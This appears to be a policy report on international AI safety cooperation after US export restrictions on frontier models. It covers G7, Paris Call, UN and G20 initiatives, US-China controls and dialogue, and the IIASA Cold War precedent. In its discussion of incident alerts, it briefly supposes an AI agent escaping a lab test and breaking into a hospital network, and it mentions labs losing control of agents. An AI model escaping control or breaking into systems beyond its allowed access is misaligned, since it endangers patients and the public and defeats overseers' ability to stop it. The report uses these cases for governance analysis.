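G7 leaders met in Evian, France, on 15 June, three days after the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. At the opening dinner, several delegates discussed an exemption with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would regain access.

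Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron led the talks and also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the scheme as a compromise, since Washington did not want to open its best models to everyone but could not entirely shut out its allies.

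The allies argued mostly on security grounds. Mythos can find flaws in an organisation's software before an attacker does. Diplomatic sources also told The National (2026) that sharing innovations among trusted partners would help stop China from catching up. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, added that American and European financial systems are interconnected. An attack on a bank in Frankfurt could therefore hurt one in New York.

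Before the order, Anthropic had let selected organisations in "more than 15 countries" use Mythos to scan their systems, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). These included organisations in healthcare, communications, power and water. The scheme would have restored some of the access they had lost, but would have given the US government a say in who received it.

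The leaders' joint statement at the summit asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes another commitment, to share "impartial evaluations" and develop common standards for assessing AI models. The leaders did not announce a trusted-partner programme at the summit, and Bitter, writing in mid-July, still described it only as something the press had reported.

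By then Lutnick had withdrawn the June order, so the allies needed an exemption less urgently. The White House's September request suggests that no G7 scheme protected even Britain's access.

A working scheme would offer access, which foreign institutes find hardest to get. The reports mention no funding for the scheme and no legal right to stay on its list. It might not include safety institutes, because the G7 discussed cyber defence much more than testing. A power company that scans its own network with Mythos learns about the network's weaknesses, but not much about whether the model is safe.

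### The Paris Call

Macron hosted another meeting on 9 November, this time to agree on principles for the safety of advanced AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the six governments that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

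More governments soon joined the declaration, which remained open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain did sign, a change from February 2025, when Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The British government complained then that the declaration lacked practical clarity about global governance.

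The developers' promise on testing is weak. They agree to support evaluations by qualified independent testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories did not say who decides what is appropriate, so the company probably will. A company could also argue that "existing arrangements" include a promise to let American officials test first. Anthropic could have signed the declaration in August and still withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September.

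Developers made a firmer commitment on shutdowns, promising mechanisms to stop any model under their control, including during training and internal use. This is useful because an institute that tests models shortly before release may never see one that the company doesn't release.

Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories supported rapid alerts about serious incidents but agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no common limits on risk, as Stanciuc notes, and no penalties for breaking a promise. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

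The most useful part of the agreement for the safety institutes may be the signatories' promise to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, methods for simulated attacks and risk assessments. American export rules exempt published material, so institutes could keep using the repository even if Washington restricted access to new models. The repository would not contain dangerous findings, because the promise covers only non-sensitive ones.

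The signatories named the Network as one body that could help make results comparable, but they did not say who would fund or run the repository. The Network appears to have no staff for the job. Only four of its ten members, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, were on the Dutch list of signatories.

Macron has suggested making agreement to the principles a condition of market access, which would put real pressure on developers. But France could hardly impose such a condition alone, because it shares a single market with the rest of the European Union. The EU's AI Act already contains a more precise version of this threat, since it lets the European Commission order a model off the market.

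### A UN framework within a year

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries would also get help to put these into practice.

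Much of this resembles what ten governments and the EU discussed at Seoul in 2024. The larger ambition is independent oversight, which the Seoul statement did not create and the Network has never had. If governments gave an international body the right to examine models, it could fill the gap the scientific panel leaves. Guterres has not published a design for such a body or explained how it would get models from companies whose government objects.

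A year is probably too short. After agreeing in September 2024 to create the scientific panel, UN members took 17 months to appoint it, even though it can only write reports. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep up the pressure.

The United States will be hard to persuade, since it voted against the panel and Chatham House says the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships to inclusive decision-making on AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts Guterres's proposal with the agreement on self-regulation that President Trump and technology executives reached in September. The General Assembly could adopt a framework over American objections, as it did with the panel, but its resolution would not bind American companies.

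Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could pay for testers in countries that have none. Participants in Barbados suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies create regional pools of chips to give poorer countries computing power. American controls on advanced chips and on data centres abroad could affect these pools directly.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted more direct protection. When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, she agreed and said it should be a condition of sale. A country of fewer than 300,000 people can't easily impose that condition on a large American company alone, but it would have a better chance if dozens of governments asked for the same clause.

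### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
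- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

UK AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's expertise. A government with no testers of its own could learn a lot from British staff, but those staff might not be free to share everything they know. Developers may object to UK AISI sharing details of an unreleased model, and some technical information might need an American licence.

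Britain is funding the effort at home. Its latest Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money has to cover tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for public services such as schools and hospitals, so the institute's share could be small.

Burnham's third principle could give testers a right of access if governments wrote it into their laws. For now the prime minister has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluation. A G20 declaration would not be legally binding either.

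The G20 includes the United States and China, so a G20 compact, unlike the Paris Call, could cover the home countries of nearly all the leading developers. But the group works by consensus, so the text may be as vague as its most reluctant member wants. The other members could proceed without the United States, as they did when it boycotted the Johannesburg summit in 2025, but a compact without it would do little for British testers, who mainly need access to American models.

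### Money, access and mandates compared

| Initiative | Money for safety work | Access to models | Binding duties | US position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | British-run secretariat | None | None | Backed the first edition, not the second |
| UN scientific panel | UN support for its own work | None | None for companies | Voted against |
| G7 "trusted partners" | None reported | Yes, for chosen countries or companies | None reported | Discussed it with allies |
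| Paris Call | None promised | "Where appropriate" | None | Took part in talks, did not sign |
| UN framework | Separate fund proposed | Independent evaluation proposed | Undecided | Opposition likely |
| Manchester Compact | British money for use at home | Checks by independent experts proposed | None so far | Its agreement is needed |

None of these initiatives yet gives a foreign safety institute a reliable right to test an American model. The G7 scheme was the only one designed to restore access that the US government had cut off, and it also depended most on that government's consent.

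### A few trusted partners or an open body

A small group fits easily into an export-control policy because officials already decide which foreigners may receive a sensitive technology, and can add an institute to a list much as they add a company. Members of a small group can examine models with their safeguards off and discuss attacks too dangerous to describe in public. They can also act quickly. If testers in London find that a new model can break into hospital networks, they can warn the developer and a few allied governments the same day. A body of 193 countries could not do this without a serious risk of a leak.

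Countries without early access can benefit as well. Suppose a trusted partner uses Mythos to find a flaw in a program that banks use worldwide. Once the software company fixes the flaw, a bank in Barbados gets the same update as a bank in Toronto. This is a good argument for giving a few capable defenders early access even if most countries have to wait.

The benefit is incomplete, because the group's members might not check the Barbadian bank's own network or notice if a model's safeguards fail in Caribbean creole. Chatham House warns that a trusted-partners scheme will increase fears of a gap in capabilities and cybersecurity between countries with access and those without. Excluded governments would also have to take the group's word that a model is safe, even though the group's members have their own commercial and military interests.

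An open body can answer these concerns better because it can draw on local testers who speak the relevant languages, collect incident reports from many countries, and publish evidence that governments outside the American alliance may trust. It also depends less on any one government's permission. The UN panel began work even though the United States voted against it, whereas Lutnick could have removed every country from a list of trusted partners with one letter.

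The open bodies can preserve that independence more easily because they have no sensitive access to lose. The US government would not want to show an unreleased model to a body with Chinese members, and a developer under an order like the one in June could not legally do so without a licence. Reaching consensus among so many governments also takes time and tends to produce cautious wording.

Governments could let a small group test the newest models and require it to publish what it safely can. The Paris Call's repository would be a suitable place for the results, and the UN panel could judge how reliable they are. The group would need to commit to publishing when it is set up, because members who later depended on Washington for access might hesitate to publish an unwelcome finding about an American model. Outsiders could not tell what had been left out.

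## The United States and China: talks between governments that restrict each other

Allied testers lost access to American models partly because of controls that Washington designed with China in mind. China is outside the Network, needs permission to buy advanced American chips, and has begun to restrict exports of its own AI technology. Yet in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. This suggests that export controls do not make safety cooperation impossible, since these talks should have been among the first to fail if they did.

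### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it rarely granted one. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the policy as a "blanket presumption of denial".

The first rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, continued selling to China by offering versions that exchanged data more slowly. The department restricted those versions too in October 2023, and in December 2024 it added controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

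The Trump administration has both tightened and relaxed the rules. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and in July it let them resume. That December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. BIS put this into practice in January with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), promising to consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

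The government collects its share indirectly, through a 25 per cent import tariff. The tariff applies because the chips must first enter the United States for laboratory tests, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The think tank CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) says the tariff amounts to a fee on exports, and describes the chips as significantly better than anything China can get at home.

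The department tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence for any data centre that serves these companies and has more than 12 million units of computing power on the department's scale. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H200s.

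The H200 is still the best chip that China can buy with a licence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent noted a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, three weeks after agreeing to the dialogue, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls are part of a draft that would add 40 entries to China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), interprets the addition of battery technologies in 2025 as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. The AI entries may reflect similar confidence.

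The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other models would need a licence. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, lists three tests, any one of which is enough to restrict a model's core technology:

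- its training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights);
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The last test could be awkward to apply because a model's rank depends on what competitors release. A company might need a licence in March and no longer need one in June, even though its own technology had not changed.

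Two exemptions in the Chinese draft matter for safety testing. One covers technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and the other covers ordinary online use of a model, including through an app or API. According to Rong, Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and would not qualify for the first exemption. A tester in London could still send it prompts under the second. The draft is clearer and more permissive about online access than the American order of June 2026, which treated foreigners' online access to Anthropic's models as an export.

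DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks in the top ten, but its weights are already public, so anyone can keep testing it. Future models may be harder to access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a company may need approval before it publishes a restricted model. The Chinese government would then have some say over which new models the Network's members could download. This could affect the members considerably, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

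Chinese officials say the aim is to prevent misuse and protect national security. Rong also points to the AI company Manus, which moved from China to Singapore and then agreed to a takeover by Meta. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. The draft would cover changes of corporate control and transfers of intellectual property, so it seems intended more to keep technology under Chinese control than to stop foreigners from studying it.

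China's draft controls on 23 AI technologies are not yet final, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

### From Geneva to the 2026 dialogue

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

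Despite serious disputes, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden also complained at the meeting about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

The current dialogue began in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and he and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September, and their teams discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage for Trump-Xi* (2026). Xi made a state visit to the United States later that week.

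The visit produced two commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments' statements. The governments would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue".

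Neither commitment specifies who will lead the dialogue. Bessent has spoken for the American side most often, and he and He Lifeng also handle the trade negotiations. In Geneva, by contrast, diplomats and security officials held the talks. Bessent's two roles are an unusual pair, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written November's rule on data centres and directed BIS to issue it.

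Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the sort of work the Network does, but there has been no public sign that CAISI will take part.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. That covers much more than the nuclear pledge of 2024, but the public evidence for it is mainly one American official's account in a television interview. They were further apart on civilian AI, with Trump rejecting global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

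There was no public report of a formal session of the dialogue by early December, although the governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange they had promised for November. Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The dialogue has had some high-level activity, but nobody outside the two governments can tell whether they have exchanged any safety information through it. The leaders' next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

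### China's safety association and proposed world organisation

China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself to foreign researchers at the Paris summit in February 2025. It represents China in discussions with safety institutes abroad. Unlike UK AISI, which is a single government laboratory, the association brings together existing universities, laboratories and government-linked research institutes.

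This loose structure is convenient for exchanging research, since American or British scientists can meet Chinese colleagues through the association without a formal agreement between governments. The structure is less suitable for urgent warnings, because a professor may not know about an incident inside a Chinese company or may need official permission to discuss it.

The Network has not admitted the association. Admitting it would make the Network's evidence more complete, since China is the second-largest developer of frontier models. But members might then be less willing to share findings about dangerous capabilities. The American government could also find it harder to justify staying, because it defends its own membership partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence.

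China has also proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang put it forward in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. The proposal covers development as well as safety and emphasises poorer countries' access to AI. That could appeal to governments that have no safety institute and little prospect of joining a list of Washington's trusted partners.

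Whichever countries join, the Chinese-led organisation could not give its members access to American models. It might give them Chinese models, training and computing power, and a place to compare test results. The United States is very unlikely to take part because Trump opposes global regulation. The organisation and the American-influenced Network could adopt separate testing methods, and a developer could then cite whichever result suited it. Members of both could avoid much of this by using the same published tests.

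### Do controls destroy the trust that safety talks need?

In safety talks, each side asks the other to admit weaknesses. A Chinese laboratory that reports losing control of an agent must trust the Americans not to use the report to justify another restriction. Export controls make that trust harder, especially when the Commerce Department runs both the controls and the American testing centre.

Export controls have also reached people who work on AI safety. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, so exports to the academy require a licence. A year earlier the academy had hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on the most serious risks from AI. The listing does not forbid conversation or the exchange of published papers, but an American university's lawyers may well advise against a joint project.

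Since 2022, new export controls have not regularly been followed by cancelled meetings, so the mistrust they create does not seem to be enough to stop official talks.

| American decision | What happened next on AI safety |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first chip controls | No official AI talks, but Biden and Xi met five weeks later |
| October 2023: controls tightened | China signed the Bletchley summit's declaration on AI safety two weeks later, and Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks within a month |
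| December 2024: memory chips added | No official AI dialogue in 2025 |
| January 2026: H200 sales allowed | Agreement in May to begin a dialogue |
| November 2026: data centres abroad restricted | Reported pledge on military decisions three days later |

The gap in 2025 fits the argument best. But a new American president had taken office, removed his predecessor's AI policies and started a trade war with China, and any of these could explain it. It is also unclear why the Geneva talks ended. The Chinese complained there about American restrictions, but there is no public evidence that they refused a second round because of them.

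China sometimes cancels talks in protest. It broke off climate and military talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and it suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. It is not publicly known to have cancelled an AI meeting over chips. In October 2026 its commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026), but Xi still met Trump the following month.

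Five events are too few to prove much, and the table covers only official meetings. Even when officials meet, mistrust could keep them to general statements. That could explain the lack of published details about the incident channel, but a channel only two months old might lack them anyway. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that some analysts think the new chip restrictions could test the limits of the improved relationship.

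### Can controls serve as bargaining material?

The opposite argument is that rivals need safety talks more than friends do. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how easily they could misunderstand each other. Bessent similarly said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". On this view, controls may even help, because each government then has something the other wants.

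China seems to want fewer controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded after the May summit that Beijing hoped to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. A government with that aim has good reason to be agreeable about AI safety, because doing so requires few concessions.

The two governments have bargained over controls. When the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese magnets made from rare earths, metals that many industries need. That autumn, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list. China in turn suspended new controls on rare earths.

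China obtained these concessions in exchange for minerals, and buyers of the H200 pay money. There is no public example of either government easing a control in return for a test result, an inspection or a promise about a dangerous model.

The best evidence of a direct link is of diplomacy delaying a control, rather than of controls affecting diplomacy. Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to Tang, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. This was only Trump's guess about a colleague's motives, and the departments involved emphasised that they had been investigating the company since 2024. Even if he was right, the aim was to protect the relationship as a whole, of which AI safety was a small part.

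A bargain over safety would also be difficult to design. Suppose Washington licensed 100,000 H200s in return for China opening its strongest closed model to foreign testers. China could stop the tests once the chips arrived. Washington could reduce that risk by licensing 10,000 chips after each round of testing. But Chinese companies are ordering few H200s, so the offer may not be worth much to them.

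Trading exceptions to export controls will also make the United States' security justification for them less convincing to China. American allies might wonder why they should enforce restrictions that Washington is willing to trade.

The rivalry argument therefore better explains why the two governments are talking, while the trust argument may explain why they have agreed on so few details. Bessent wants to keep the subjects separate, and said that competition would not affect the agreement on military use. Separation would also be sensible for the incident channel, because a warning system is of little use if either side might switch it off during a dispute about tariffs.

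### What the two sides could tell each other

Both governments exempt, or propose to exempt, published information from their export controls, so they could already exchange a good deal. The table gives the likely position under American export rules and China's October draft. It leaves out other laws that could also apply, such as those on state secrets and personal data.

| Information | American rules | China's draft |
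|---|---|---|
| Published papers, test methods and open software | Free | Free |
| Published results for open-weight models | Free | Free |
| A basic warning that an incident has happened | Probably free | Probably free |
| Answers from a closed model used online | Disputed since June 2026 | Free |
| Unpublished ways to break a model's safeguards | May need a licence | Uncertain |
| Unpublished methods for AI-generated malicious code | May need a licence | Banned |
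| Weights of a leading closed model | The government can require a licence | Licence needed, or banned for the most sensitive models |

Company policy affects online testing as much as the law does. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a Chinese institute cannot simply open an account. American testers can use many Chinese models online or download them, and CAISI has published assessments of several. China's safety association could do the same with American open-weight models. The two sides could start by comparing their scores on each other's published tests.

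An incident alert could be useful without transferring much technology. If an AI agent escaped during a test at a Chinese company and broke into a hospital network in Ohio, the Chinese government could tell Washington when the agent escaped, which systems it had reached, which internet addresses it was using and how to block it. The hospital could act on this without the model's weights or source code.

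The harder case is an attack that uses a new technique. American engineers might need a sample of the agent's code to repair the flaw, and a full explanation of how the agent produced the code would help them find similar flaws. The sample might be allowed, but the explanation could fall under the draft's ban on exporting methods for AI-generated malicious code. An American official who wanted to send the same material to Beijing would be unsure whether a model's dangerous output counts as controlled technology.

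The two governments could solve this by exempting emergency alerts from their own rules. They would need to name the offices allowed to send alerts, define a serious incident and list the technical details an alert may contain. They could do this without lifting any controls on chips. China could still add the exemption to its October draft before the draft becomes final.

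## A Cold War research institute that lost its American government funding

The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, yet scientists from both countries worked together at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. Scientific bodies from twelve countries founded the institute in 1972. It survived after the US government withdrew its support ten years later. IIASA is a useful comparison because its history covers the decades after the US changed its policy, while the oldest AI safety institute is only three years old.

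### Academies as members

Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study large problems with many connected parts, such as a country's energy supply. In 1966, President Lyndon Johnson backed the idea of an East–West institute as one of several "bridge-building" measures towards the Soviet bloc. Looser export controls were another. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) describes the six years of negotiation that followed. McDonald worked at IIASA, and the history relies mainly on American documents.

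East Germany was a serious obstacle, because the Soviet Union wanted to include it and the United States did not recognise it. So the negotiators decided that academies and similar bodies would join instead of governments. The National Academy of Sciences became the American member and the Royal Society the British one. Governments still provided most of the money. Howard Raiffa, the first director, explained in a talk printed in IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years* that the National Science Foundation, a government agency, passed the American funds to the non-governmental Academy.

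The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of the budget, and the other members split the last third equally. The planned budget was $3 million, so each superpower would pay $1 million and each of the ten other founding members about $100,000. An American would direct the institute, a Soviet would chair its council, and each bloc could veto important decisions.

IIASA did no confidential research, partly so that spies would find little of interest there. Raiffa kept no secret files and never locked his office. Some members wanted to approve papers before publication, but the institute settled for printing a disclaimer that the views were the author's own. It also favoured long-range problems, where governments were less likely to interfere.

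### Why Washington stopped paying

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and chose to pressure the Soviet Union rather than build ties with it. His administration proposed halving the 1982 budget of the National Science Foundation's international division, which decided to stop funding IIASA. Officials argued that other programmes mattered more, that the Soviet Union gave too little in return, and that the research was poor. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration removed it from the next budget and added national security to its reasons.

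Congress disagreed with the original reasons but left the judgement on security to the president. In March 1982 Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, confirmed the decision in a letter, citing "Soviet abuse of the Institute" and martial law in Poland. The National Academy of Sciences then gave notice that it would leave at the end of the year.

The cancelled American contribution was small. Meadows (1987), an environmental scientist who knew the institute well, put it at $2.3 million a year. McDonald gives the Soviet payment for 1982 as $1.92 million, and the two countries were supposed to pay the same amount.

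The suspicion of espionage had been public since 1981, when a British magazine accused the institute's Soviet secretary, Arkady Belozerov, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it but resigned immediately and went home.

According to Meadows, the administration also claimed that American technical secrets were reaching the East through the institute. She called this laughable, since its experts studied subjects such as water pollution, and the Soviets could have copied its computers and software from a hundred other places. Meadows was defending colleagues, but the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed classified documents and also wanted to stay. McDonald reports that people still disagreed about the secret record in the late 1990s. Some thought it justified the decision, and others thought it was an embarrassment to American intelligence. Both sides could have been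 partly right, because an intelligence officer can use a job at a harmless institute as cover for spying elsewhere.

### Cold War export controls

Western governments coordinated their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee based in Paris. The United States also embargoed computer exports to the Soviet Union. In 1970, during the negotiations over IIASA, Soviet officials hinted in a confidential paper that they might join only if the institute was exempt from this embargo. The Americans did not take the hint seriously, and the Soviets dropped the matter. The institute managed without an exemption, apparently because its work did not need the most advanced machines. Meadows described its computers in 1987 as "antiquated".

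American rules also covered re-export, so sending American equipment on from Austria to Moscow could require permission. IIASA had set up the first permanent East-West computer links for research, which probably gave officials another reason to worry. During the 1980s the institute rearranged its international connections, and in 1989 two security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspected its computers. It also had the re-export rules for its equipment clarified and adopted new procedures. McDonald learned that some of the institute's actions had helped reassure Washington but could not establish which.

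Export controls therefore affected the institute's equipment but left it free to study the subjects it had chosen.

### How a private academy kept the American seat

Because the members were academies, American membership could continue without government support. A planning group that included both former directors found a replacement, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, which took over the membership on 1 January 1983. The society raised $1.15 million for that year, or 57 per cent of the American dues. For the years without public money, it sought funding from private foundations and companies.

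| Period | American money for IIASA | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | About $1.9 million due | Federal government |
| 1983 | $1.15 million | Private donors |
| Fiscal 1987 | $455,000 in public money | National Science Foundation, for named projects |
| Fiscal 1988 | $550,000 in public money | National Science Foundation, for named projects |
| Fiscal 1989 | $884,000 in public money | National Science Foundation, for named projects and young scientists |
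| From 1992 | Full American contribution | Federal government |

The institute lost a programme through which American companies had paid for research useful to industry. The Soviet Union nearly left as well. The two superpowers had paid equal shares, which made the institute acceptable to both, but once the US government stopped paying, Soviet critics had a reason to stop too. Senior Soviet officials had already decided to withdraw when Jermen Gvishiani, the Soviet chairman of the council, persuaded his superior to intervene. His superior then won over Yuri Andropov, who was about to become the Soviet leader.

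The Soviet Union kept paying its 1982 amount but refused later increases for inflation. Most East European members cut their payments in hard currency to match the American shortfall. By 1987 the Americans were paying about half of what they owed, and the council formally lowered the contributions accordingly.

Britain also had a nongovernmental membership, but lost it. The Royal Society withdrew after the American government did, and an engineering body willing to replace it could not find the money. Meadows blames Reagan for persuading Margaret Thatcher to end British participation. Whatever the cause, nongovernmental membership gave a country a way to stay but did not provide the money. McDonald notes that no other member ever raised enough private money to survive a complete loss of government funding, and credits the large American foundations for the Americans' success in doing so.

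Public money returned slowly and with conditions. In 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to allow support for individual projects after a security review. Congress provided $500,000 for 1986, but in March 1987 the White House rejected the first proposal after a wait of about a year and a half. Later proposals were more successful, though each review took more than a year. A grant record on Grantome, a database of research awards, lists projects on population ageing, climate impacts and computer-aided manufacturing. The State Department had to confirm that a later award was consistent with American foreign policy.

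In 1989 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences told the government that it would give up the American membership in IIASA unless Washington restored full support by the end of the year. The timing was good, because the Cold War was ending and President George Bush wanted more research on climate change after other countries had criticised American reluctance to cut emissions. In December Bush decided to support IIASA again. According to a second Grantome record, the institute's research was to be "redirected towards issues of concern to the United States", especially global environmental change. The council adopted a plan along those lines in 1991, and other members had similar interests.

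Full American funding resumed in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. The National Academies took back the membership in 2003. HigherGov, a site that tracks government awards, lists a $6.8 million National Science Foundation grant to IIASA for the three years to July 2025.

IIASA therefore survived without American government support, remained active and kept much of its function. In the mid-1980s its researchers estimated how global warming would affect farming around the world. From 1986 a UN commission used one of their models to support negotiations on air pollution in Europe. The institute was less successful as a bridge between governments. McDonald found many friendships and joint papers but little evidence that they influenced official policy. Solly Zuckerman, who had led much of the planning for IIASA,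 wrote in 1988 that there was "little to boast about" on East–West understanding.

### How long international organisations live

IIASA may have been unusually lucky. Statistical studies of organisations created by governments give a better idea of the odds.

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 39 per cent had ceased to exist by 2015. These had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within twenty years of their founding. Governments formally dissolved 58 without a successor, and another 48 lapsed through inactivity. Successors replaced 61 more, and 40 merged with or joined another body, so an organisation's work does not always end when the organisation does. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) likewise found that 21 of 26 major organisations that closed had passed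 on some of their legal arrangements or assets.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared the organisations using survival analysis, which estimates how different features change the risk of ceasing to exist over time. Those with worldwide membership or several purposes lasted longer. Scientific and technical bodies were more likely to survive than others, while security bodies were less likely to. AI safety institutes do technical work on a security problem, so it is hard to say which pattern they would follow.

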